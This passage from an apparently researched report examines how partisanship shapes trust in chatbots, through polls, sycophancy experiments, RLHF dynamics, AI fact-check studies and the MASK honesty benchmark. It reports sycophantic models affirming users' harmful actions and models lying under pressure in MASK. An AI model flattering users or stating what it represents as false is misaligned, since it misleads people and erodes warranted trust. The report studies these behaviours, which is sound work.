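| Media reporting is rarely or never factual | 45% | 18% | 41% |

The parties differ by at most five points over AI, compared with 27 points over the media. The four-point gap in the Verasight survey could easily be due to chance in a sample of that size. The Center Square describes the people in the first row as trusting AI "a great deal", but the figures probably include those who trust it somewhat, because 57% of all respondents expressed little or no trust. The question also combines accuracy with lack of bias, so someone who thinks chatbots get their facts right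 but favor Democrats has no clear way to answer it.

The parties can differ more in how much they trust a chatbot's sources than in how much they trust the chatbot. In 2024, 72% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans had at least moderate trust in information about the government from federal agencies. AP-NORC found that by 2026 the figures were 41% for Democrats and 49% for Republicans. A chatbot that cites the FBI may therefore reassure different people than it would have two years earlier. 19% of adults had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about crime, and 46% had little or none.

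### Liking AI and seeing it as slanted

Republicans view AI more favorably than Democrats do, even though they saw more left slant in chatbot answers. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that in early October, 54% of Republicans viewed AI favorably and 39% unfavorably, a net rating of +15, compared with +1 among all Americans. An earlier survey in Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* gave net ratings of +17 for Republicans, +2 for Democrats and −8 for independents.

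OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived left slant in the first run of the 2025 study, but the company has a better reputation among Republicans than among Democrats. Axios (2026) reports that the difference between the two parties' reputation scores for OpenAI grew from 1 point in 2024 to 12 points in 2026.

Changes in Washington may account for part of this. Axios notes that the White House changed hands during those two years. Over a similar period, Democrats became more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). People may also like AI because it saves them time, or dislike it because they fear for their jobs, without thinking about its politics.

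General opinions of AI can also change much faster than chatbots' answers do. Republicans' net rating of AI rose from −1 to +15 between September and October 2026, and answers about taxes or immigration are unlikely to have changed enough in a month to cause that. A developer who wants to know whether Republicans think its model is slanted would learn little from a poll on whether they like AI. Ratings of actual answers are more useful, though those from 2025 are of models that companies have since replaced.

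Like buttons have a similar weakness. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told Fox Business that a like or dislike doesn't show whether the user was reacting to slant. They also warned that training models to give users what they like could create echo chambers.

### What the polls leave out

These surveys ask about trust, bias and facts, but not whether chatbots lie. A person who tells AP-NORC that chatbot results are rarely factual may think the models make mistakes, that their developers bias them, or that they state things they internally represent as false. The 2025 ratings are more specific because they concern particular answers and the direction of their bias. But Grimmer's question about which answer was "more biased" doesn't distinguish an honest but politically slanted answer from an attempt to mislead.

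The polls also don't record whether the chatbot answers people had in mind were true. Someone may distrust chatbots because one invented a court case, or because one correctly said that crime had fallen, and both count as the same response.

Other researchers check the accuracy of AI answers without asking what users thought of them. Before the 2026 Scottish election, the British think tank Demos asked AI services about three constituencies and found misinformation in the responses to 34% of its questions, including invented scandals and wrong election dates. About one in five UK adults said they had used a chatbot or AI search for information on those elections, according to *Voters are using AI to fact-check*. Neither figure measures how many people noticed false answers or rejected true ones.

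The same article reports that Forum AI, which has experts judge chatbots' answers, found material flaws in about 90% of answers to questions about the US midterms. A flaw could be a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. The figure doesn't separate error from slant, and none of these flaws shows that a model said something it internally represented as false.

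## Experiments with agreeable and disagreeable chatbots

Researchers can test whether contradicting people makes them distrust a chatbot by randomly assigning them to one that takes their side or one that doesn't. Surveys and conversation logs can't establish this, because the distrust might have another cause, such as the topic or the quality of the answer. Several teams have run such experiments, on politics, personal quarrels and self-driving cars.

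### Arguing about politics

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated how much they supported gun control and how certain they were, before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to validate and affirm the person's view, instructed another to question that view and open the person to other perspectives, and gave a third no instructions. A control group chatted about dogs and cats.

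The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three other topics (abortion, immigration and universal healthcare). The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. It dropped the uninstructed chatbot and tested two versions each of the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots, one that offered facts and one that merely agreed or disagreed. Each experiment had roughly similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

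People tended to see the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. They also preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose them over the disagreeable ones.

The conversations changed opinions only slightly. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that attitudes became 2.68 percentage points more extreme after a conversation with the sycophantic chatbot and 2.28 points less extreme, compared with the control group, after one with the disagreeable chatbot. Certainty rose by 4.04 points with the sycophantic chatbot and fell with the disagreeable one. The researchers had expected the uninstructed GPT-4o to make attitudes more extreme too, but it had no significant effect.

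In the third experiment, sycophantic chatbots left people with more extreme attitudes than disagreeable ones did, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. People's enjoyment, however, came mainly from the validation. The facts could all have been true, as in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, where a chatbot misled its users by choosing which truths to mention.

People were partly right to see the disagreeable chatbots as biased. Those chatbots had instructions to question whatever the person believed, so a supporter of gun control would have heard mostly arguments against it. But the sycophantic chatbots were just as one-sided in the other direction, and people tended not to notice. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people overlook bias in their favor than that they imagine bias against them.

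These experiments also provide little evidence about honest contradiction. An honest chatbot would disagree with a user only when it represented the user's belief as false, but these chatbots were instructed to agree or disagree. The topics were largely questions of values, so often neither side was simply wrong. Participants rated bias, which someone can perceive without suspecting a lie.

People may spot a one-sided answer more easily when they compare two answers side by side than in a conversation. This could be why survey participants in both parties preferred unslanted answers.

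### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models affirm what users have done or plan to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only posts where the forum had decided the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts, and affirmed 47% of the harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

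Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% seems to be a gap in percentage points, since the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero. The rates count only answers that clearly affirmed the user's action or clearly didn't. On the requests for advice, 885 of the median model's 3,027 answers did one or the other.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from the Reddit posts. They read either a reply that affirmed their behavior or one that agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed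 it with a chatbot in eight rounds of live chat. The sycophantic chatbot affirmed people about as often as leading commercial models do.

The table shows the estimated effect of getting a sycophantic answer, in points on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
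| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Trust in integrity is the closest of these measures to perceived honesty. In the imagined disputes, most people on the forum would have endorsed the reply that contradicted participants, yet participants rated it more than half a point lower on integrity. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so the lower rating may sometimes have been fair.

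Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, so it is unclear whether affirmation raised trust or contradiction lowered it. They report that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. People may therefore give a chatbot that avoids taking sides some of the trust they give a sycophantic one.

Cheng and colleagues report that participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found such remarks in 7% of participants' comments on the sycophantic model and 8% of comments on the other. The difference is not significant, so there is no clear evidence that agreement made a model seem more objective. Still, the participants who praised the sycophantic model's objectivity had missed that it was simply taking their side.

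This mistake may matter because, in the experiment that varied the source, sycophantic replies did more to convince participants that they were right when they saw the adviser as objective. Participants trusted a reply less if they thought an AI rather than a human had written it, but sycophancy influenced their judgment about as much in either case.

### When people notice flattery

Agreement can make a chatbot seem less sincere. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 Americans each discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots based on GPT-4o. Two chatbots started out balanced and gradually moved toward the user's opinion, while the other two stayed balanced. One chatbot in each pair was warm and enthusiastic, and the other was neutral and detached. Participants then rated whether their chatbot's messages felt artificial or insincere, and whether it was pretending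 in order to please them. The table gives the authenticity scores, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Moved toward the user's opinion | Stayed balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Detached | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Sycophancy made the friendly chatbot seem less authentic and the detached one more authentic. One participant called the friendly, agreeable chatbot "VERY disingenuous" and compared it to a yes-man. Another complained that it agreed with everything she said but added little. A third thought the chatbot had agreed with him because he was making good points, not because of its programming.

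Sun and Wang conclude that sycophancy from a friendly chatbot lowers trust by making the chatbot seem inauthentic. But sycophancy also made people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws, which went along with higher trust. This could have offset the loss of trust, so the evidence that sycophancy lowers trust in a friendly chatbot overall is weaker than the evidence that it makes the chatbot seem less sincere. The manipulation was also subtle. When asked whether the chatbot had adapted its views to theirs, participants rated the sycophantic versions 4.58 out of 7 on average and the balanced ones 4.01.

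This study compared a sycophantic chatbot with a balanced one, whereas Rathje and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with an openly disagreeable one. People could, without contradiction, prefer balanced chatbots to sycophantic ones and sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones.

The form of sycophancy also matters. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, had 877 people read conversations between a chatbot and someone else, then rate the chatbot. The ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. Readers tended to like the chatbot more when they saw more excitement and less when they saw more obsequiousness, while uncritical agreement had mixed associations. A chatbot that never questions a user's assumptions may therefore avoid the bad impression that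 gushing praise creates, although it is more likely than the praise to leave the user with a false belief.

Rehani and colleagues' readers judged conversations in which they had no stake, but people who use a sycophantic chatbot themselves can fail to notice the sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 beginners solved problems with a more sycophantic and a less sycophantic chatbot, and most could not tell the two apart. Five noticed slight differences but attributed them to features such as tone, formatting or depth of explanation.

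One participant in that study was sure that a machine learning model with only six input features was not overfitting (matching its training data so closely that it does badly on new data). The chatbot said that overfitting was the problem, and the participant later rated it as unreliable for that reason. The study treats this as a case of trusting a chatbot too little.

A chatbot that disagrees with users and then gives way can lose credibility too. Song (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, found that trust differed among people who talked to an agreeing, a neutral or an opposing chatbot. Two people in the opposing group considered their chatbot less reliable because they noticed that it sometimes changed its opinions. Two people are very few, but their reaction makes sense, since a chatbot that abandons its position under pressure gives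 users reason to doubt both of its answers.

Bayes' rule helps explain why flattery is harder to detect than opposition. In the earlier worked example, user A is 90% sure of each belief and sees a 10% chance that the source is slanted. Suppose A instead sees a 10% chance that the source is a flatterer that always agrees. A expects a competent source to agree 82% of the time, so each agreement is only weak evidence of flattery. The source has to agree with ten beliefs before A considers flattery more likely than competence, whereas two contradictions were enough to make slant the most likely explanation.

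A user who is less sure of their beliefs should detect flattery sooner. If A were only 60% sure of each belief, flattery would become the most likely explanation after the chatbot had agreed four times. The people with the firmest beliefs are therefore the slowest to suspect a sycophantic chatbot and the quickest to suspect an honest one that contradicts them.

### How ratings become training

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Typically, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. The chatbot then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers like those that scored well. If people slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model will score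 those answers higher, and the chatbot will learn to agree.

This process can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Suppose raters prefer one kind of answer over another with probability *p*. In the standard mathematical treatment, ideal training multiplies the odds that the chatbot gives the preferred kind by

(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))^(1/β)

where β is a setting that controls how closely the chatbot must stick to its earlier behavior. A smaller β allows a bigger change.

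For example, suppose a chatbot initially agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and raters who hold that belief choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. With β at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 7.6, and the chatbot ends up agreeing 65% of the time. With β at 0.1, it agrees 94% of the time. If the raters had instead looked up the facts and chosen the correct answer 60% of the time, agreement would have fallen to about 3% with β at 0.2. The raters who chose the agreeing answer may all have thought it was more accurate, without wanting the chatbot to lie.

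Developers train models on human preferences and on other signals, some of which reward accuracy. But early evidence suggests that preference data favors agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) attributes chatbots' agreeableness partly to training on human preferences. In its example, a user who asks whether movies are getting longer will probably get an affirming reply, and so will a user who asks whether they are getting shorter.

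In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too sycophantic. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Developers can also produce sycophancy by training a chatbot to be warmer. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes models that made more errors after such training. To isolate sycophancy, the researchers asked each question with and without a user's mistaken belief, and looked for errors that appeared only when the user stated the belief. If Sun and Wang are right that a warm chatbot seems less authentic when it agrees with its user than when it stays balanced, combining warmth with sycophancy is unfortunate even for a developer who cares only about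 appearances.

People may want less agreement than this implies. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants got AI advice on 30 kinds of decision. The AI was measurably sycophantic, flattering participants and favoring considerations that supported their initial leanings. Yet on average its advice moved them away from those leanings, contrary to most surveyed experts' predictions. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect. Participants did not prefer greater sycophancy, and leading models were not becoming more sycophantic over time.

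Schwardmann's results give developers less reason to fear that an honest chatbot will lose users. They don't contradict the finding that people penalize a chatbot for opposing them, because Schwardmann's participants were comparing degrees of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, and Rathje and colleagues compared validation with a deliberate challenge. People might penalize a chatbot that says they are wrong even if they don't want more flattery than chatbots already give them. They may also accept advice on a decision more easily than criticism of their behavior in a quarrel.

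### Ratings and reputations

Users' ratings also reflect what they have heard about a model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. Each person first saw a page that either described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker one, so someone using GPT-3.5 might have thought it was GPT-5. Participants then used the model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny acronyms.

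Before using their model, people who had seen an inflated description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had seen an understated one. The gap narrowed with use but did not close. The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the work, which depended on the model's actual capability.

Morabito and colleagues then looked at what predicted how people's ratings changed during the session. In the table, 0 means no relationship, and 1 would mean that a difference of one standard deviation in the predictor went with a difference of one standard deviation in the rating change.

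| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in confidence at working with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither figure for quality is statistically significant, possibly in part because quality was hard to measure. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated only weakly with those of human raters (about 0.30), though the human raters agreed with one another no better. Random errors in the scores would hide some of the relationship between quality and ratings, but probably not all of it, because the same scores distinguished work done with stronger models from work done with weaker ones.

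The tasks didn't involve political beliefs or contradiction, and nobody rated the models' honesty. But expectations could plausibly also affect how honest a model seems when it contradicts a user's political beliefs. If a company advertises its chatbot as neutral, a user may give it the benefit of the doubt at first and feel more let down when it contradicts them. A user who has heard that the chatbot is "woke" may see the same contradiction as confirmation.

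Morabito and colleagues recommend that anyone collecting ratings either hide which model is being rated or measure what people expected of it. Hiding the model's name would keep its reputation from affecting the training data, but it would not remove the preference for agreement, because raters would still know their own beliefs.

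## Experiments with partisan labels and AI fact-checks

A user who has heard that a chatbot favors the other party may take its corrections less seriously, even when they are accurate. Both sides have given people reasons for suspicion, with President Trump issuing an executive order against "woke AI" and some left-wing organizers urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Researchers have tested the effect of such reputations by assigning a chatbot a partisan reputation and by using chatbots that already lean one way or are known for it.

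### A chatbot on the other side

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that conflict with the consensus among academic economists, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 people each discussed one such belief with GPT-4.1 for three rounds. The researchers instructed the model to persuade them of the economists' view without making up evidence.

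Before the conversation, each participant saw one of four screens, chosen at random. The first gave no information. The second warned that no AI system is perfectly neutral, without naming a direction of bias. The third said that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party. Republicans read about left-leaning material from the mainstream media and academic sources, and Democrats read about right-leaning material from cable news and X. The fourth added true details about the political ties of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help reelect Biden, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

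Among participants given no information, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the message about training data and by 0.86 after the one that also mentioned Altman, so the messages reduced the correction by 23% (95% confidence interval 9% to 35%) and 28% (16% to 40%). The message that mentioned Altman also lowered the share of people who abandoned the belief altogether, from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general warning that AI can be biased had no detectable effect, so it seems to matter much less than a claim that the AI is biased against one's own side.

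Without any message, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. The messages raised this suspicion in both parties and reduced persuasion by similar amounts in both. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no sign that the effect depended on how strongly people identified with their party or how much they trusted AI beforehand.

Surprisingly, the messages also worked whether or not the mistaken belief was typical of the participant's party. Suppose a Democrat thinks that tax cuts pay for themselves and reads that ChatGPT leans right. When ChatGPT then argues that tax cuts lose revenue, it is arguing against its supposed side, which should make it more credible. Participants in this position seem to have discounted the chatbot's arguments in general, without working out which side its supposed bias would favor.

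People who saw the stronger message wrote and argued more. To measure arguing, a language model compared pairs of transcripts and judged which person had done more to challenge the chatbot, demand justification or offer counterarguments. This is close to what this report means by pushback. There was little evidence that the message made people more dismissive or less engaged. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this pattern best fits motivated reasoning. It also fits a more charitable explanation, since people who have just read that a source is slanted have good reason to question it closely.

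### Fact-checkers that lean left or right

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two chatbots that actually differed in their politics. Both used GPT-5.1 and searched the web. One took a left-leaning perspective and drew on outlets such as the *Guardian* and *Mother Jones*. The other took a right-leaning perspective and drew on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Nobody told participants outright that the bots were liberal or conservative, but participants saw examples of the outlets, and colored labels marked each source as left or right. Most participants perceived the lean correctly.

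The two experiments had 705 participants in total. Each person rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They then questioned a bot about each headline and rated the headline again. In the first experiment, everyone used both bots, for four headlines each. In the second, people chose one bot for all eight. The table shows the average change in trust.

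| Headline | Bot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered trust in false ones, even when the bot's perceived politics differed from the participant's. In the first experiment, trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the bot shared the participant's politics, but He and colleagues call the difference negligible. For false headlines, the bot's perceived politics made no detectable difference.

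There was one exception. When a bot confirmed a true headline that was good news for the other side, trust rose less among participants who saw the bot as politically distant from themselves than among those who saw it as moderately distant. The difference was small to medium. In a random pair of ratings, one from each group, the larger rise would come from the moderately distant group more often than from the distant group, by 27 percentage points. Ratings from participants who saw the bot as politically close did not differ significantly from those of either group.

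Bayes' rule could explain this exception. Suppose a conservative reads a true headline that flatters Democrats, and a left-leaning bot confirms it. A slanted bot would confirm it whether or not it was true, so the verdict is weak evidence. By the same reasoning, a left-leaning bot should have trouble convincing a conservative that a headline flattering Republicans is false, but He and colleagues found no such pattern. People already trusted false headlines less, which may have left less room for a difference. The exception could also be partly due to chance, because it appeared only in the first experiment. The second could not test it well, since most participants chose a bot that shared their politics.

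A bot's politics can also affect whether people choose to use it. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. People learned from either bot when they used it, but many would not have picked the one with opposing politics.

### When the fact-checker is wrong

The two bots in He and colleagues' study usually labeled headlines correctly, partly because they had to consult fact-checking websites where possible. The left-leaning bot correctly labeled about 90% of headlines. The right-leaning one correctly labeled 80% to 86% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones.

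People also believed the bots when the bots were wrong. Wrongly calling a true headline false lowered trust in it by about as much as correctly confirming a true headline raised it. If people reacted as they did in the first experiment, a bot that answered only "true" or "false" would have to be right about more than 51% of true headlines to raise average trust in them.

In an older experiment with a less accurate fact-checker, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT's fact-checks did not generally help people tell true headlines from false ones. ChatGPT labeled only 15% of the true headlines as true. He and colleagues point out that ChatGPT had no web search and that some of the headlines were older, so it often lacked the information it needed. Participants also saw screenshots of its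 answers and could not ask it questions.

### Asking Grok and Perplexity

On X, people can tag Musk's chatbot Grok or the AI search service Perplexity in a reply to ask whether a post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied such requests from February to September 2025 in *@Grok Is This True?*. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?* that a later version of Renault, Mosleh and Rand's paper, from September 2026, counts 1,555,275 requests in English.

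People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Members of both parties were more likely to request checks of posts by Republicans, and both bots rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often than Democrats'. Professional fact-checkers and members of the public did the same in earlier research. Even an accurate bot may seem hostile to Republicans because it contradicts their posts more often.

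When an AI fact-check contradicts someone, that person is often not the one who requested it. Users usually tag Grok under a post that someone else wrote, and Wack and Warren note that some do so to mock the writer. In their sample from early 2026, Grok judged 51.4% of the posts true among those on which it gave a clear verdict. A request therefore doesn't show what the requester believed, or whether the answer agreed with their views.

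In the February version of Renault and colleagues' paper, the two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had checked. On 13.6%, one bot rated the claim true and the other rated it false. The other disagreements were milder. Since Republicans tend to ask one bot and Democrats the other, they will sometimes get opposite answers about the same post.

Agreement with human fact-checkers was not much higher. The September version compares Grok-3 with three professionals on 188 posts. Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3% of the time. A disagreement between Grok and a professional is therefore only weak evidence that Grok made a mistake, and even weaker evidence that it is biased. The low agreement also suggests many of these posts were hard to classify as simply true or false.

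Users often got little they could check, as in the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied. Wack and Warren found that Grok named a source or gave a link in 30.4% of its answers and referred only to unnamed reports or searches in 59.8%.

Renault and colleagues tested whether a bot's name affects how people respond to its answers, in a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When participants knew which model had written a fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. Grok's association with Musk is a likely reason. Republicans consult Grok more, so they presumably also gave its verdicts more weight.

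Grok's reputation may not match its answers. Participants in the late 2025 ratings saw it as left-leaning, but *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) found that it was the only model tested whose default answers didn't lean liberal overall. Putting Grok's name on an answer can divide people along party lines even if they would see no partisan lean in the same answer without the name.

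### Are machines more credible than people?

People might accept corrections from AI that they would reject from a human fact-checker if they saw AI as more neutral. Guohou Shan, Jason Thatcher and Sunil Wattal tested this in two online experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and the United Kingdom, described in University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives*. Participants saw true and false posts about topics such as vaccines, immigration and taxes. Each post had an AI fact-check, a human one or none, and appeared to come from a source with a high or low reputation.

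AI fact-checks reduced belief in false posts more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and often relied more on the reputation of the news source. Thatcher suggests that conservatives trust humans as familiar and predictable, while progressives may trust the technology.

The article's title overstates this result. AI fact-checks had an advantage over human ones mainly among progressives, but they may still have influenced conservatives, who responded equally to both. The sample is also small for comparing ideological groups in two countries.

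By contrast, Isolde Hegemann (2025) reports in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* that AI fact-checks can do more than traditional ones to discourage Republicans from sharing false posts by other Republicans. The two results are compatible if AI fact-checks make some people hesitate to share a post without changing whether they believe it. Republicans may also see a human fact-checker who contradicts another Republican as a political opponent, and an AI system might avoid that suspicion as long as people don't associate it with a party.

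In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, Natasha Goel and colleagues (2025) asked more directly whether ChatGPT changes minds because people consider it trustworthy. Every participant discussed a false or unsupported belief with GPT-4o, but the researchers told some that they were talking to ChatGPT, some to a human expert, and some to an ordinary person. The conversations reduced confidence in all the beliefs tested except Republican-aligned beliefs about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. Overall, 29% of participants switched from an inaccurate belief to a more accurate one.

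The label "human expert" increased belief change, but the label "ChatGPT" did not. Goel concludes that the messages' content probably matters more than who people think sent them. The result also suggests that AI had no special credibility, so it seems odd at first that DiGiuseppe and Robison could weaken ChatGPT's influence by attacking its neutrality.

### Moving toward a source one distrusts

People can see a source as biased and still be influenced by it. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, participants who had read that ChatGPT favored the other party argued with it more and rated it as less persuasive, but they still came to agree much less with the mistaken belief. People in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw the disagreeable chatbots as highly biased, yet their attitudes became less extreme after talking to them.

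This can be rational, as the worked example about crime shows. User A, who was 90% sure that violent crime had risen and saw a 10% chance that the source was slanted, was still about 75% sure after one denial. If A had first read a message that doubled the suspected chance of slant to 20%, with the other possibilities shrinking in proportion, then after the same denial A would think the source about 50% likely to be slanted and only 28% likely to be competent and honest. A's belief that crime had risen would still fall, from 90% to about 79%.

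In this example the message makes the fall in A's belief 28% smaller, the same reduction as in the experiment. The match is a coincidence, because the experiment measured agreement instead of probability, but the example shows that a fairly small increase in suspicion can produce an effect of this size. It also shows why a user can sincerely accuse a chatbot of bias and still become less sure of their own position, because an answer carries some information as long as its source might be honest.

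The stronger message lowered participants' rating of ChatGPT's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations, their willingness to use it again to challenge their opinions by 0.20, and their general trust in chatbots by 0.10. The drop in willingness may matter more over time than the smaller correction. A person who is persuaded once but doesn't come back will miss later corrections, and people who avoid a chatbot because of its reputation may receive few corrections.

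A developer who measured only perceived bias would therefore underestimate how much a distrusted chatbot can inform people. But belief change doesn't show whether a chatbot deserves trust either, since people also moved toward the views of He and colleagues' bots when the bots were wrong. A change measured minutes after a conversation also may not last. The field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) is a reason to be careful about drawing long-term conclusions from single sessions.

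### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree most sharply over whether a chatbot's political side matters when it corrects someone. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that it clearly did, while He and colleagues found that it mostly did not.

The kind of belief could explain some of this. DiGiuseppe and Robison chose beliefs that each participant already held at least moderately, while the study by He and colleagues used recent headlines, on which many people probably had no settled view. A user who is unsure whether a headline is true has less to defend than one who has long believed that trade deficits destroy jobs.

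The studies also differed in how people learned about the chatbot's politics. DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that the chatbot might be biased against them, and the stronger message tied it to a politician from the other party. He and colleagues left people to infer its political leaning from a list of outlets, which may have felt less like a warning. Their bots also linked to sources, so participants could judge the evidence, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed GPT-4.1 to be as persuasive as possible. Believing a persuader's argument requires more trust than believing a claim with a link to a news report.

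He and colleagues had no politically neutral bot for comparison. If participants discounted both bots somewhat because both were visibly partisan, comparing the two would not reveal it. Some conservatives may also have found Breitbart unconvincing, since more than a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning bot when they had the option.

Goel's result is easier to reconcile with the experiment on partisan messages. People who saw the label "ChatGPT" knew which system they were talking to, but the label didn't indicate that it was against them. Most people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group still had no strong opinion about the politics of chatbots, so the name alone would have given them little reason to distrust it. Grok is different because many people already associate it with Musk, and naming it was enough to divide them.

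Timing may also explain why Shan, Thatcher and Wattal found that progressives responded better to AI. They used news from 2020 and 2022, when few people connected AI with a political party, so their participants were probably reacting to the idea of AI in general. A participant in late 2026 might instead react to a particular company and its owner. Repeating the experiment with the names Grok, ChatGPT and Perplexity in place of "AI" would show whether progressives still responded better to all of them or only to those they didn't associate with the other side.

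## Measuring a model's honesty without relying on users' agreement

People's reactions to a correction depend on what they already believe and what they have heard about the chatbot, so they are a poor measure of its honesty. A developer can instead compare what a model tells a user with what it internally represents as true. This comparison doesn't depend on the user's opinion or on whether the model is right, which the developer can check separately.

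### Answers with and without pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* is the best-known test of this kind. It has 1,500 cases, 500 of them private so that developers can't train models on them. Each case is about a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). Ren and colleagues take every model through the same steps:

1. They ask about the claim three times with nothing at stake. For yes-or-no claims, they add two related questions to see whether the answers fit together.
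2. Separately, they give the model a reason to say something false. It might have to write a press statement for a company with something to hide, or continue a draft that contains a falsehood.
3. A second language model works out which version of the claim each answer commits to. "Some people say" counts as no commitment, while "all scientific evidence indicates" counts as a clear one.
4. A program compares the pressured answer with the unpressured one. If they conflict, the model lied. The program also compares the unpressured answer with the truth, which gives a separate score for accuracy.

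When the benchmark came out in March 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in about 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. None of the leading models was plainly honest more than 46% of the time, although the most capable ones got over 70% of the facts right when nobody pressured them. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated at 0.87 with accuracy but at −0.60 with honesty, so a developer can't use accuracy as a substitute for honesty. Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring, because smaller models contradict themselves more often and the benchmark never counts a model without a stable position as lying.

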